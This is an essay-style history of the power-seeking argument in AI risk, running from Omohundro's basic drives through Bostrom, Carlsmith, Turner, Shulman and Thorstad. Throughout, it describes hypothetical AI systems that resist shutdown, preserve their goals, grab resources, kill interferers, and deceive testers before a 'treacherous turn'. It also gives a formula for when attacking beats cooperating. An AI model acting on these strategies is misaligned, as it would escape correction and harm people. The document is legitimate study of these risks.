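# How power-seeking became the central idea in arguments about AI risk

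## The argument and its terms

In writing about the risks of artificial intelligence, power-seeking means acting to gain or keep power, and the term usually refers to an AI system doing so in ways its makers did not intend. Many arguments that advanced AI could end in catastrophe now rest on the claim that power would be useful to an AI with almost any goal, so the AI might take it from people. Philosophers and computer scientists have worked on this claim since the late 2000s and still disagree about how much follows from it. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of the philosophical debate, Bales, D’Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024) found a small group who treat human extinction as the default outcome of advanced AI, others who think catastrophe unlikely but worth taking seriously, and some who doubt even that.

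In outline the argument runs like this:

1. People build an AI system that has a goal, in the sense that it makes plans and acts on them to bring about some outcome.
2. The system is very capable. It outdoes the best humans at things like research, strategy or persuasion, and it understands its own situation well enough to foresee what more power would let it do.
3. Its goal differs from the one its makers had in mind.
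4. Whatever the goal is, power would help to reach it.
5. The system therefore tries to gain power and to keep it, including against people who want to correct it or turn it off.
6. It succeeds, alone or along with other such systems, and people permanently lose control of the future.

The argument's steps vary between versions. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (Hadshar, 2023) has four. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021), a long report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, has six premises, one of them about the incentives to build such systems. Carlsmith restated the report's argument in 2025.

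Bales and colleagues collect the usual explanations of why anyone would release such a machine and how it could gain power. The system would be useful, rival companies and governments would be in a hurry, and it might look safe during development and turn dangerous only afterwards. It might gain power by being much cleverer than people, or through sheer numbers, since software is easy to copy. People might also hand power over, as when an army gives an AI control of its drones. The argument doesn't require the machine to be conscious or to have humanlike feelings.

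### Goals and means

A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, while an instrumental goal is something it wants as a means to something else. Someone saving for a house, for example, wants the savings only as a means to the house. When the agent is a piece of software, "wants" is shorthand. Carlsmith requires only that the system come close enough to choosing plans by their likely results for people to predict its behaviour on that basis.

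In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) argues that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, a claim he calls the orthogonality thesis. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, which can serve a silly goal as effectively as a noble one. His examples of possible goals include counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay and calculating the digits of pi for ever. The thesis is about which machines could exist, so it does not imply that such machines are likely, or that engineers could easily give a machine the goal they choose.

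The orthogonality thesis is meant to rebut the hopeful reply that a machine clever enough to be dangerous would also be wise enough to be good. Müller and Cannon defend a version of that reply in a 2021 paper, which Bales and colleagues discuss. They accept orthogonality for Bostrom's narrow kind of intelligence, but argue that a machine would threaten humanity only if it could also reflect on its own goals, and that a machine able to do this might not keep an arbitrary one. Bales and colleagues answer that many people in history have threatened large parts of humanity without reflecting on their goals in this way. That seems a fair answer to the claim that danger requires reflection, but it leaves open what a machine that did reflect would conclude.

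Orthogonality alone would make an advanced machine hard to predict, since it could have any final goal. Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with very different final goals would find the same instrumental goals useful, which would make such a machine somewhat more predictable.

### Three machines

A system that proves mathematical theorems, one that makes paperclips (Bostrom's best-known example) and one that looks for a cure for a disease have unrelated goals, but all three could use more money. The theorem-prover could hire research assistants or pay for computers to search through possible proofs, as Bales and colleagues suggest. The paperclip-maker could buy wire and factories, and the medical system could pay for laboratories and trials. More computers would also help the theorem-prover search further, the paperclip-maker design better machines and the medical system design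 better drugs.

A system that has been turned off can't prove theorems, make paperclips or search for a cure. Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, uses the example of a chess program. If its goal is to play good chess, it should try to stay on, because it can't play when it is off. The same reasoning applies to almost any other goal. Omohundro, a computer scientist and one of the first to set out the argument, has parallel sentences for why a system should gather resources, make copies of itself, improve its own algorithms and resist a change of goal. A chess program has reason to resist being converted to draughts, for example, because it would then play less chess, which is a loss by the standard of its present goal.

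None of the three machines has to enjoy being alive or giving orders. Most people value survival partly for its own sake, but the paperclip-maker could value it purely as a means of making paperclips.

Some goals are exceptions. A machine whose goal is to turn itself off has no use for survival, a case that Omohundro sets aside as "perverse", and a machine whose goal is to do nothing has little use for money. The example also assumes that the work is unfinished and that nobody else would do it as well. If the medical system expected its replacement to find the cure sooner, its own goal would give it a reason to accept being switched off. Bostrom makes the related point that the survival of one particular machine may matter little to software that can copy itself, so long as something with the same goal carries on.

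The argument so far concerns what would be useful to a machine, which leaves open what the machine will do. Thorstad (2026) illustrates the difference in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, a philosopher's critique of the argument. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. An agent with several goals may turn down a useful means because it would interfere with the others. Thorstad also distinguishes seeking some power from seeking so much that humanity permanently loses its own. He wants his monthly pay, for example, but has no desire to dominate the world.

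So power can be useful to almost any agent without AI systems seizing it. Carlsmith, who defends the argument, accepts this. He treats the link between bad objectives and power-seeking as an empirical claim, and allows that training might produce systems that never consider plans for gaining power. He doubts it will, because such a system would have to understand that power would help and still ignore this every time. Bales and colleagues add that even if power is useful for most *possible* goals, it may not be useful for the goals that real systems end up with, because human intentions and training methods will narrow those down.

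### Power and misalignment

Power here means the ability to bring about a wide range of outcomes. This is broader than authority over other people, so electricity, money and persuasiveness all count. Carlsmith similarly defines power as the sort of thing that helps many kinds of agent pursue many kinds of objective, and he suggests that "options-seeking" might mislead people less than "power-seeking".

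Carlsmith concedes that defining power as whatever helps with most objectives makes power useful almost by definition. The argument therefore depends on the more specific claims that money, computers, influence and freedom from shutdown are power in this sense, and that a machine will seek them. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019), by the AI researcher Alexander Turner and his co-authors, gave the idea a mathematical form, in which an agent's power is, roughly, how well it could do on average across many possible goals. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), by Turner and Prasad Tadepalli, extends the results to agents that do not choose perfectly.

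An AI is misaligned if it has goals, or acts on goals, that its makers did not intend. Some authors apply the term to an AI's goals, while Carlsmith applies it to behaviour. Neither use covers plain incompetence. A trading program that lost money because it misjudged a share price was still pursuing the goal its makers intended.

An AI can be misaligned without seeking power. Carlsmith gives the example of an AI that runs an electrical grid. Its engineers want it to supply both town A and town B, but because of a flaw in its objectives, it supplies only town A during certain storms. The people of town B may suffer badly, but the engineers can still take the system off the grid. It doesn't try to stop them, and it doesn't break into other computers to improve its calculations. A system that did those things would be far more dangerous, even with the same flaw in its objectives.

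Software can also seek power without being misaligned. For example, a company that tells its software to earn money is asking it to seek a kind of power, and the software does so out of obedience.

### The older rival

An earlier explanation of the danger, the wrong-values account, does not need most of this argument. On this account, the danger is that an AI pursues an objective that differs from what people want. People usually trace the idea to the story of King Midas and to tales of genies who grant wishes literally.

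*From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden et al., 2023) traces the modern version of the argument to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000. In his default scenario, the first AI able to improve itself would have at least the potential for nearly absolute physical power over the world, simply because it would improve so fast. Since the scenario took this power for granted, Yudkowsky's proposals were about the values that would guide its use. He wanted a "Friendly" AI, meaning one that was benevolent on the whole. Later he suggested that a powerful AI should carry out what humanity would wish for if people knew more and thought faster, an idea he called coherent extrapolated volition.

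The computer scientist Stuart Russell gives one of the account's most vivid examples in his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, which Thorstad quotes. Someone asks a superintelligent system to cure cancer as quickly as possible. Within weeks it has given tumours to every living person, because that is the fastest way to run the trials. The objective is plainly at fault, but the story leaves out how the system became able to do this to everyone on Earth.

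Power-seeking fills that gap, and many versions of the argument combine the two accounts. Bostrom's paperclip-maker has the wrong values, and because of them it gathers resources and fends off interference. His 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which brought these ideas to a wide public, contains both accounts. The two accounts suggest different remedies, however. If wrong values are the danger, someone has to find the right ones and get them into the machine, and a small error could be fatal. People can live with a machine whose values are somewhat off if the danger is power-seeking, provided that it does not seek more power or resist correction. Carlsmith makes the same point, noting that a cleaning robot does not need to share its owner's politics.

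It is also hard to tell from the wrong-values account which errors matter. Thorstad imagines a system that cares slightly too much about people drinking green tea. The system is misaligned, strictly speaking, but nobody would worry about it. The power-seeking account offers a way to distinguish this system from a catastrophic one, though Thorstad thinks its defenders have yet to show that real systems would be catastrophic.

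### Three jobs for one idea

Writers on AI risk use power-seeking for three purposes, and it is easy to run them together.

The idea of power-seeking was first used as a step in an argument. *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro 2007, published in conference proceedings in February 2008) argues that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will tend to protect themselves and acquire resources unless something explicitly counteracts the tendency. Bostrom and Carlsmith also use the idea this way, to explain how a flaw in a machine's goals could threaten everyone. Without it, their argument supports only the risk of local harm, such as the town without electricity.

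People also use "power-seeking" as a label for sorting scenarios. The UK's 2023 AI Safety Summit dealt with two broad kinds of risk, misuse and loss of control, and Hadshar treats misaligned power-seeking as one class within loss of control. An official can use the label without accepting the argument, for example by listing power-seeking as a risk while thinking it very improbable.

Finally, researchers can try to measure power-seeking. In an OpenAI experiment by Baker and colleagues, published in 2020, two teams of simulated agents played hide-and-seek. The agents earned rewards only for hiding or finding, but they learned to take blocks and ramps and lock them in place. Carlsmith considers this a rudimentary case of acquiring resources, but admits that it is unclear how much the agents were planning. Researchers can also test language models by asking them questions. In 2022 Perez and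 colleagues found that larger models, and models with more training on human feedback, were more inclined to say that they wanted power and wanted to avoid shutdown. These answers don't show that the models would act on such desires, and in October 2023 Hadshar knew of no public example of an AI system engaged in misaligned power-seeking.

Evidence for one of these uses may lend little support to another. The argument could be right even if no system of its day behaved as it predicts, and several researchers Hadshar interviewed put more weight on concepts than on experiments. A model might also acquire resources in a test because its training had rewarded doing so. That result would matter for safety, but it would not show what the argument predicts, which is that a model will work out that resources would serve some other goal.

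"Power-seeking became central to AI risk" can mean that the leading arguments depend on it, that institutions use it to classify risks, or that researchers test for it. These developments happened at different times.

| Date | Work | What it contributed | Main use of the idea |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | Omohundro, *The Basic AI Drives* | Self-protection and resource acquisition as tendencies of advanced AI | Step in an argument |
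| 2012 | Bostrom, *The Superintelligent Will* | Statements of orthogonality and instrumental convergence | Step in an argument |
| 2014 | Bostrom, *Superintelligence* | Both theses in a book for a wide public | Step in an argument |
| 2019 | Russell, *Human Compatible* | The danger of machines that pursue a badly specified objective | Mainly the wrong-values account |
| 2020 | Baker and colleagues, hide-and-seek experiment | Simulated agents that learn to control objects without direct reward for it | Behaviour to measure |
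| 2021 | Carlsmith, *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* | A full argument for catastrophe, built on power-seeking | Step in an argument |
| 2021 (first posted 2019) | Turner and colleagues, *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* | A formal definition of power, and theorems about optimal agents | Step in an argument |
| 2022 | Turner and Tadepalli, *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* | Theorems for agents that do not choose optimally | Step in an argument |
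| 2022 | Perez and colleagues, tests of language models | Rates at which models express a desire for power | Behaviour to measure |
| 2023 | UK AI Safety Summit | Loss of control as a heading beside misuse | Label |
| 2023 | Hadshar, *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* | A review of arguments and experiments together | All three |
| 2024 | Bales and colleagues, *Artificial Intelligence* | A survey of the "Problem of Power-Seeking" and objections to it | Step in an argument |
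| 2025 | Carlsmith, restatement of the 2021 report | The six premises again | Step in an argument |
| 2026 | Thorstad, *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* | The case that neither the informal arguments nor the theorems reach catastrophe | Step in an argument, disputed |

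## Omohundro's basic drives and the writing before them

Computer scientists wrote about machines that might surpass people long before anyone explained why such machines would gather resources or resist shutdown. In his 1950 paper "Computing Machinery and Intelligence", Alan Turing asked whether a machine could think and admitted that he had no very convincing positive arguments for his view. Burden et al. recount that he still defended conjecture because it can suggest useful lines of research.

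The statistician I. J. Good went further in 1965. He reasoned that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that far outdid people at every intellectual activity would design better machines than they could. Good called the result an intelligence explosion, which *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues, 2010) summarizes as machines improving on themselves in turn, with each step opening up others. Good thought the first such machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". He allowed that it might not be docile, but he gave no reason in that passage why it wouldn't be.

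An example usually credited to Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, does give a reason for an AI to seize resources. An AI sets out to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, and decides to consume the Earth to build supercomputers that can search through proofs faster. It isn't hostile to people, but it needs material for the computers. *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) cites a standard AI textbook for the story, while the Alignment Forum's encyclopedia entry *Riemann hypothesis catastrophe* says only that it may have come from Minsky. The story covers just one goal and one resource, so it doesn't show whether a machine with a different goal would do the same.

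Yudkowsky (2001), in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, used the story to make a point about values, replacing the Earth with the Solar System. He imagined a sceptic raising it against any short definition of friendliness, and replied that the story upsets people because they all know the machine is behaving badly. He suggested that if an AI could fully understand the judgement behind that reaction, its designers might not have to compromise. Yudkowsky also warned against picturing an AI as a resentful human being. His section titles describe selfishness as an evolved trait and political rebellion by AIs as an absurdity. This did not wholly reassure him, since he thought it prudent to assume that nobody could restrain an AI by force.

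Yudkowsky's best-known example from 2008 still centred on values. *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip* (Loosemore, 2014) quotes it at length. Programmers train an AI to recognise smiling faces as a sign of human happiness, and once it is powerful enough, it fills the galaxy with tiny smiley faces. Yudkowsky also wrote that year that an AI need not hate people to destroy them, because they are made of atoms that it could use for something else. This is close to Minsky's story. Yudkowsky had in mind an AI with molecular nanotechnology, the ability to build things atom by atom, so it would not need robot armies or blackmail.

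### The chess robot

Omohundro tried to show that the trouble would arise with almost any goal. He presented his paper at a workshop in Memphis in March 2008. The roboticist Ron Arkin had just ended a talk on military robots by suggesting that some listeners might wish he were discussing chess machines. In the transcript, published as *AGI-08 Talk*, Omohundro (2009) replies that even a chess robot could be harmful. Unless its designers were very careful, he said, it would behave like a human sociopath obsessed with chess and would resist being unplugged, break into other machines to copy itself, and steal resources.

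Omohundro used "intelligent system" to mean one that takes the actions most likely to achieve its goal. He thought his argument applied to any sufficiently powerful system of this kind, whatever its goal and whether engineers had built it from neural networks, theorem provers or anything else.

Omohundro called the resulting tendencies "drives" because they will be present unless something explicitly counteracts them. Psychologists use the word for an aroused state with a bodily cause, such as hunger. In an example from an old version of Wikipedia's *Instrumental convergence*, a person who fills in tax forms every year has a drive in Omohundro's sense, but no craving for tax forms. The definition allows for engineers to counteract a drive, so the claim doesn't imply that the tendencies are inevitable. This also makes the claim harder to test, because a defender can always suppose that something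 in a well-behaved system is counteracting the drive.

### From self-improvement to resources

The argument in Omohundro (2008) starts with self-improvement. A system that finds a faster algorithm or a better way of learning only has to make the change once, and it performs better from then on. A bad change could last just as long, particularly if it subtly altered the system's goals, so the system also has reason to study itself closely before changing anything. Omohundro thought it hopeless to forbid self-modification, because a system that couldn't touch its own code might build another system to run the improved version, or add a new layer on top of the old code. The argument assumes that the system can predict the effects of changing itself, and that its goal extends far enough into the future to make the effort worthwhile. A program that only has to win one game in the next ten minutes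 has little to gain from redesigning itself.

The next drive is towards rationality in the economist's sense. Economists describe an agent's preferences with a utility function U, which gives each outcome a number. A rational agent then picks the action *a* with the highest expected utility:

EU(*a*) = Σ P(*o* | *a*) × U(*o*)

P(*o* | *a*) is the probability the agent gives to outcome *o* if it takes action *a*, and the sum runs over all outcomes. By a theorem that goes back to John von Neumann, an agent that doesn't behave as if it were doing this can lose resources and get nothing in return. Omohundro's example is someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. Starting in Memphis, this person pays to go to Chicago, then to New York, then back to Memphis, and has spent three fares to end up in the same place. In markets and in nature, rivals exploit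 such weaknesses, which pushes people and animals to lose them. But this pressure works only on weaknesses that some rival is already exploiting, whereas a self-improving AI could look for all of them in advance and remove any that didn't take too many resources to fix.

This is probably the weakest step in the argument, because it assumes that an agent will respond to such losses by turning itself into a utility maximiser. The traveller could also notice the loop and stay at home. Burden et al. point out that people don't obviously maximise a utility function, so human-level intelligence can't require it, though they leave open whether a superintelligence would. The theorem also doesn't restrict what an agent may value, so a perfectly rational agent could care about people's safety as easily as about chess.

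A system with a utility function has reason to preserve it, because it judges any proposed change by the function it has now. If an arsonist offered to make a book-loving system want to burn books, the system would foresee the burning and refuse. The assumption is that the system cares about what happens in the world and expects its future actions to depend on its future goals. In his talk Omohundro allowed three exceptions:

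- The utility function might refer to itself, for example by rewarding the system for the time during which its stored utility function has the value zero.
- Storing the function might take up so much space that the system would gain by deleting parts it never expected to use.
- A system might add a taste for revenge to its goals and show this to its rivals, so that they would believe its threats. Omohundro credited this case to Carl Shulman, a researcher who had commented on the paper.

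Omohundro thought the first two unlikely in practice. The third is more interesting because other agents could bring it about. *Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013) adds that a system very short of money might accept payment to promote a marketer's products, and that a defeated system might prefer having its goals changed to being destroyed.

A system should also protect the way it measures success. Suppose a chess robot counts its wins. If its goal is to make that count as large as possible, it can stop playing and just raise the count, much as rats with wires in their pleasure centres gave up food to keep pressing a lever. Omohundro thought designers could avoid this by defining the goal as what they want to happen in the world. That is fairly easy for chess but much harder for something like human happiness, as the smiley faces suggest.

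A chess program can't play when it is off, so it has reason to protect itself. In the 2013 version of the argument, a chess robot would have reason to harden its body, back up its data and keep copies of itself in many places. If it thought a roboticist would keep trying to unplug it, it would have reason to kill the roboticist, since nothing in a utility function about chess counts against murder. This last step requires that the robot give no weight to the roboticist's life and expect the killing to let it play more games. If it expected the police to dismantle it afterwards, it would have a reason not to kill.

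Omohundro's last two drives concern resources. Almost any goal goes better with more space, time, matter and usable energy, and a system that cares only about its goal has no built-in concern for anyone it hurts while acquiring them. The chess robot could use money for books and tutors, and computers to run its algorithms, so it has a motive to rob banks and break into computers. It also benefits from acquiring resources early, because it can use them for longer and keep others from taking them. In the 2013 version, this incentive becomes a drive to explore, even into space, where most resources are.

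The argument that an AI will acquire resources depends on the assumptions that more is always better and that taking resources is worth the trouble. Omohundro's chess robot has the goal of winning as many games as possible, so no amount of computing power is enough. A robot designed to win ten games and then stop would quickly run out of uses for money. LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* also mentions a system whose goal is to use as few resources as possible.

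The drive toward efficiency needs the weakest assumption of the drives, which is only that resources are limited and the goal requires them. A system should waste nothing and should divide its resources so that the last unit of energy or memory adds the same expected utility wherever it goes. Otherwise, the system could do better by moving a unit to a part that would get more out of it. Omohundro calls this the resource balance principle, and it gives a system no reason to take resources from others.

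### Where power comes in

In his 2013 restatement, Omohundro groups these drives under self-protection, acquiring resources, efficiency and self-improvement. Power is not one of the drives, and domination appears only as one of five ways to get others' resources, along with trade, manipulation, theft and murder. When he calls a system "powerful", he usually means that it is capable.

Later writers would put much of this under power. In Omohundro's scheme, resistance to shutdown, copies in many places and defences against interference come under self-protection, while money, computers and influence over people come under resources. This division usefully shows that each part needs its own argument. A system that already had all the computing power it could use, for example, might have a strong reason to stay on but little reason to acquire anything. Bostrom's 2012 list of instrumental goals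 didn't include power as a separate item either.

### Early objections

Some critics objected that no existing program behaves like the chess robot. *The fantasies around "basic AI drives"*, a blog post from the European research project Responsible Intelligent Systems, argues that a chess program searches only through chess positions. Its goal has no meaning outside them, so more computing power would never lead it to steal money or attack its opponent. The post grants that a program able to search through actions in the wider world might well find these strategies, and says nobody should be surprised if a military drone that has learned chess kills its opponent.

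The post is right about ordinary chess programs, and Omohundro's choice of example invites the objection. But he was writing about systems that can predict how their actions will affect the world, and for those systems the post concedes most of what his argument requires. The remaining dispute is whether anyone can build a system that plans over the world at large. The post expresses doubt, because the space of possibilities would be infinite in so many dimensions.

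Loosemore also objected to Omohundro's confidence about what advanced systems "will" do. As of 2014, nobody had built a general-purpose AI of the logical, utility-maximising kind that Loosemore took him to assume. Loosemore preferred designs in which many weak constraints act together and no single goal statement controls everything. He thought the roughly seven billion human minds already in existence worked somewhat like that. Their example is a good reason to doubt that every intelligent system will become a utility maximiser, but a weaker reason to doubt the drives themselves, because people also protect themselves and acquire resources, sometimes by robbing banks. Omohundro himself compared machines to people, remarking that laws usually keep human sociopaths from doing harm. He wanted machines to have cooperative goals and to be subject to similar laws.

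The AI researcher Mark Waser accepted that intelligent machines were dangerous without precautions, but thought intelligence itself would help reduce the danger. In *Discovering the Foundations of a Universal System of Ethics* (2008), he called ethics an attractor in the space of intelligent behaviour, meaning a state towards which intelligent systems tend to move. Cooperation and trade are also useful for most goals, so a clever agent should learn to get on with others. Omohundro described rationality in much the same way, as a state he thought self-improving systems would approach as they gained resources.

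Waser points out a real gap in the chess-robot story, where the robot goes straight from wanting money to robbing banks. Trade often takes fewer resources than theft, and a thief has to worry about being caught. The standard reply is that such an agent cooperates only while it benefits from doing so. In Benson-Tilsen and Soares's formal model, agents trade for as long as they gain more from trading than they could by taking the resources. A machine that needed people's factories and goodwill would have reason to be honest, but it might lose that reason once it could do without them. Waser seems to have wanted something firmer, since *Implementing a Safe "Seed" Self* discusses giving machines moral emotions that they can't alter.

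Shulman (2010), in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, asked when the drives would lead to catastrophe. Omohundro's reasoning looks most alarming for an AI strong enough to be sure of winning a conflict. Shulman considered an AI that might defeat humanity but couldn't count on it. Such an AI is less likely to succeed if it attacks, so it has less motive to try. It has to compare what it expects from cooperation with what it expects from aggression, including the chance of failure.

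The comparison is easy to write down. Let *W* be the AI's utility if it attacks and wins, *L* its utility if it attacks and loses, *C* its utility if it cooperates, and *p* its chance of winning. Then it does better by attacking only if

*p* > (*C* − *L*) / (*W* − *L*)

Suppose winning is worth 100 to the AI, losing 0 and cooperating 60. It should attack only if its chance of winning is above 60%. If people could make cooperation worth 95, the threshold would rise to 95%. Shulman suggested two ways to narrow the gap in value between cooperating and winning, in case robustly safe AI proved infeasible. Designers could build systems whose demands people can satisfy with few resources, and people could credibly commit to treating a cooperative AI well.

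This is a better account of the danger than the chess robot example because it makes the outcome depend on the AI's strength and on what people offer it. The same drive for resources can lead a weak system to trade and a strong one to attack. The account is less reassuring if the AI expects to become stronger, since it could cooperate until its chance of winning passed the threshold.

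## Bostrom's argument that almost any goal leads to the same means

Omohundro argued that a machine with almost any goal would protect itself and gather resources, but he largely took for granted that a very intelligent machine could have a goal as narrow as winning at chess. In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), Bostrom defends these two claims separately, and he credits Omohundro with the pioneering papers on the first.

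### Intelligence without wisdom

The orthogonality thesis is the claim that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. One objection is that a sufficiently intelligent agent would discover moral truths, and that believing them would change what it wanted. The eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume held that beliefs alone never move anyone to act, because action also takes a desire. If Hume was right, a machine could know every moral truth and still want only to make paperclips.

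Bostrom doesn't want the thesis to depend on Hume. He points out that a machine might have a desire strong enough to override any moral belief, or might be highly intelligent without having the relevant beliefs. Its mind might even be so alien that it contained nothing like beliefs or desires.

Bostrom also separates intelligence from rationality. The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future suffering except when it falls on a Tuesday, and so would choose agony next Tuesday over slight pain on Wednesday. Parfit thought this preference irrational. Bostrom takes no side, because the man could still be superb at planning, and a machine with that skill could greatly affect the world whether or not philosophers would call it rational.

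All this supports a claim about which machines are possible. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticizes people for defending this modest claim and then reasoning as if they had shown that hostile AI is likely. The criticism partly applies to Bostrom. He states the thesis carefully, but he adds that a machine with a simple goal would be easier to build than one with humanlike values. He gives little argument for this engineering claim, which matters more to the size of the risk than the thesis does.

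### Five useful means

Bostrom suggests three ways to predict what a machine will do, even though it could have almost any goal. If its designers succeeded in giving it the goal they chose, an observer can predict its behavior from that goal. If it is a digital copy of a human brain, the observer can predict its behavior from human motives. If neither is true, the observer can still work out what would be useful to the machine whatever its goal.

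The last method relies on the instrumental convergence thesis. Bostrom writes that "several instrumental values can be identified which are convergent", meaning that attaining them would make an agent more likely to reach its goal "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations". He infers that they are "likely to be pursued by many intelligent agents". Thorstad treats the claim that agents will pursue these values as separate from the claim that the values are useful. "Many" is also weaker than "almost any", the phrase Bostrom uses when he introduces the idea informally.

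He discusses five of these values, and gives exceptions to most of them:

- Self-preservation, for the reason Omohundro gave.
- Goal-content integrity, or keeping the same final goals, again for Omohundro's reason. But an agent might adopt keeping its promises as a new final goal, and let others verify this, so that they would trust it enough to make deals. People also change their goals knowingly, as when someone who doesn't much like children decides to have one and expects to love it.
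- Cognitive enhancement. Better reasoning leads to better decisions, but it has costs, and an agent with reliable advisers may not need it. The larva of the sea squirt swims about until it finds a good rock, attaches itself for life and then digests part of its own brain.
- Technological perfection. Better technology produces more of what an agent values from the same materials. Whether it is better depends on the agent, however, and the handloom weavers who opposed mechanical looms may have had good reasons.
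- Resource acquisition. An agent can turn matter and energy into almost anything, given good enough technology.

Omohundro expected machines to remove any inconsistency in their reasoning that could cost them money. Bostrom is more cautious, and replies that someone whose beliefs would lead them to accept losing bets can refuse to bet.

Bostrom argues that even a machine with a modest goal may have reason to acquire more resources than the goal seems to require. Suppose a machine has to make 32 paperclips and tries to maximise the probability that it has done so. After making them, it can check the count. If the probability of a mistake is ε before the check and a smaller number ε′ after it, the check is worth ε − ε′ to the machine. Each further check is worth less, but always something, so a machine with no better use for its resources would keep acquiring instruments and checking for ever.

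The example works only if the machine gives no weight to the resources it uses. If it gave them even slight weight, it would stop once another check was no longer worth the resources. It would also stop if it were designed to do so once it was 99% sure.

Bostrom concludes that a superintelligence with almost any goal would colonise the reachable universe. This would take very few resources with spacecraft that build copies of themselves, since one successful launch would be enough. Even a machine that cared only about its home planet could use distant matter to build defences and computers. But Bostrom draws this conclusion for what he calls a singleton, an agent with no serious rivals that can decide global policy alone. The strongest version of his thesis is therefore about what a machine would do with power it already had. He grants that expansion may not be worthwhile for agents that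 lack the technology or have equally powerful competitors.

### What each thesis rules out

The two theses answer different reasons for not worrying. The orthogonality thesis means that nobody can assume a superintelligent machine would be good. The instrumental convergence thesis implies that even a machine with an odd goal that seems harmless, such as calculating the digits of pi, would have reasons to interfere with human life, because its computers would need matter and energy and people might turn it off.

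The argument for risk needs both theses. If intelligence made machines good, a machine that gathered resources would presumably use them well. And if machines with strange goals had no reason to gather resources, any number of them could calculate pi without harming anyone.

Bostrom allows that people might arrange things so that helping them was the machine's best way to calculate pi. But if the machine later expected to calculate more digits by destroying humanity, its behaviour "would instantly take a sinister turn". Shulman had described the same comparison between cooperation and attack in 2010, and in both accounts the machine's choice depends on how strong it is.

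### Doom as the default outcome

A main subject of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) is how one machine could gain a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead in technology and other resources large enough to allow complete world domination. An AI that improved itself very quickly might gain such a lead before any rival caught up. Bostrom compares humanity's position to that of gorillas, whose fate now depends more on humans than on the gorillas themselves. He expects humanity to get only one chance, because an unfriendly superintelligence would prevent people from replacing it or changing its preferences.

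The argument for doom combines the two theses with the possibility that the first superintelligence gains a decisive strategic advantage. That superintelligence might not share human values, and with almost any other goal it would have reason to take the resources people live on and to remove people who threatened it. *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, a map of the book's central argument, concludes that existential catastrophe is "a plausible default outcome" of an intelligence explosion, which is more guarded than a prediction. Bostrom phrases his chapter title as a question, "Is the default outcome doom?", and warns in the preface that many of the book's points are probably wrong.

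The conclusion is much weaker if the AI lacks a decisive strategic advantage. Bostrom compares a powerful AI to a billionaire's charitable foundation. Even if the foundation drifts from its founder's purposes, it has reason to obey the law and pay its staff properly, because the authorities could otherwise fine it or shut it down. Similar pressures could restrain an AI as long as others were strong enough to apply them. Bostrom thinks this would probably require either slow progress or careful coordination between projects, so that none pulled far ahead.

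He also considers incentives that the AI's makers could control. In one scheme, the AI wants only a series of secret codes, which its makers hand over while it cooperates. The first code is worth 99% of all the utility the AI can ever have, the second is worth 99% of what remains, and so on. Bostrom supposes that the AI has less than a 1% risk of losing the next code if it cooperates and at least a 2% risk if it rebels. If losing one code means losing the rest, cooperation is worth more than 0.99 × 0.99 = 0.9801 of the maximum, while rebellion is worth at most 0.98 even if it otherwise goes perfectly, so the AI narrowly prefers to cooperate. It might not cooperate if it doubted that its makers would keep handing over the codes, and the scheme is little use if they can't tell whether the AI's work is good for them.

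Long experience of well-behaved AI might not help either. In a passage from the book that also appeared separately as *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, Bostrom imagines a period when smarter cars have fewer accidents and smarter military robots kill fewer bystanders. People conclude that smarter AI is safer. Researchers then test a promising general AI in a closed environment, find it cooperative and let it out. The AI cooperates while it is weak, then strikes without warning once it is strong enough, which Bostrom calls the treacherous turn.

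The AI needn't even care about its own survival. It might deliberately malfunction in some reassuring way, so that engineers would shut it down, think they had learned something, and put more trust in a successor with a similar goal.

This makes testing difficult, because a test that both a safe AI and a deceptive one would pass doesn't help researchers tell which one they have. But the deceptive AI has to understand that it is being tested, plan far ahead and never slip. Some earlier systems would probably try this and do it badly, giving researchers a chance to catch them, though Bostrom's story includes no such stage.

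### Power as the means, wrong values as the fault

Bostrom gives another example of a treacherous turn, in which an AI's final goal is to make its project's sponsor happy. At first it gives helpful answers and earns money, but later it works out that electrodes in the pleasure centres of the sponsor's brain would achieve the goal more reliably. If it is still too weak to get away with this, it hides the idea until nobody can stop it. Bostrom calls this kind of failure perverse instantiation, in which a machine achieves its stated goal in a way its makers never intended. The plan is bad because of the AI's goal, although the AI needs power to carry it out.

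According to *Is Artificial Intelligence a Threat?* (Chen, 2014), Bostrom invented the paperclip maximiser to expose the mistake of picturing a superintelligence as a particularly clever maths nerd. The machine reasons correctly about paperclips, but its makers gave it a goal that takes no account of people.

Bostrom had long seen giving AI the right values as the remedy. Bostrom (2006), in *Ethical issues in advanced artificial intelligence*, wrote that a superintelligence might become unstoppably powerful, so its makers had to give it human-friendly motivations. Muehlhauser and Bostrom (2014), in *Why We Need Friendly AI*, likewise wrote that handing control to machines is risky because they might not share human values.

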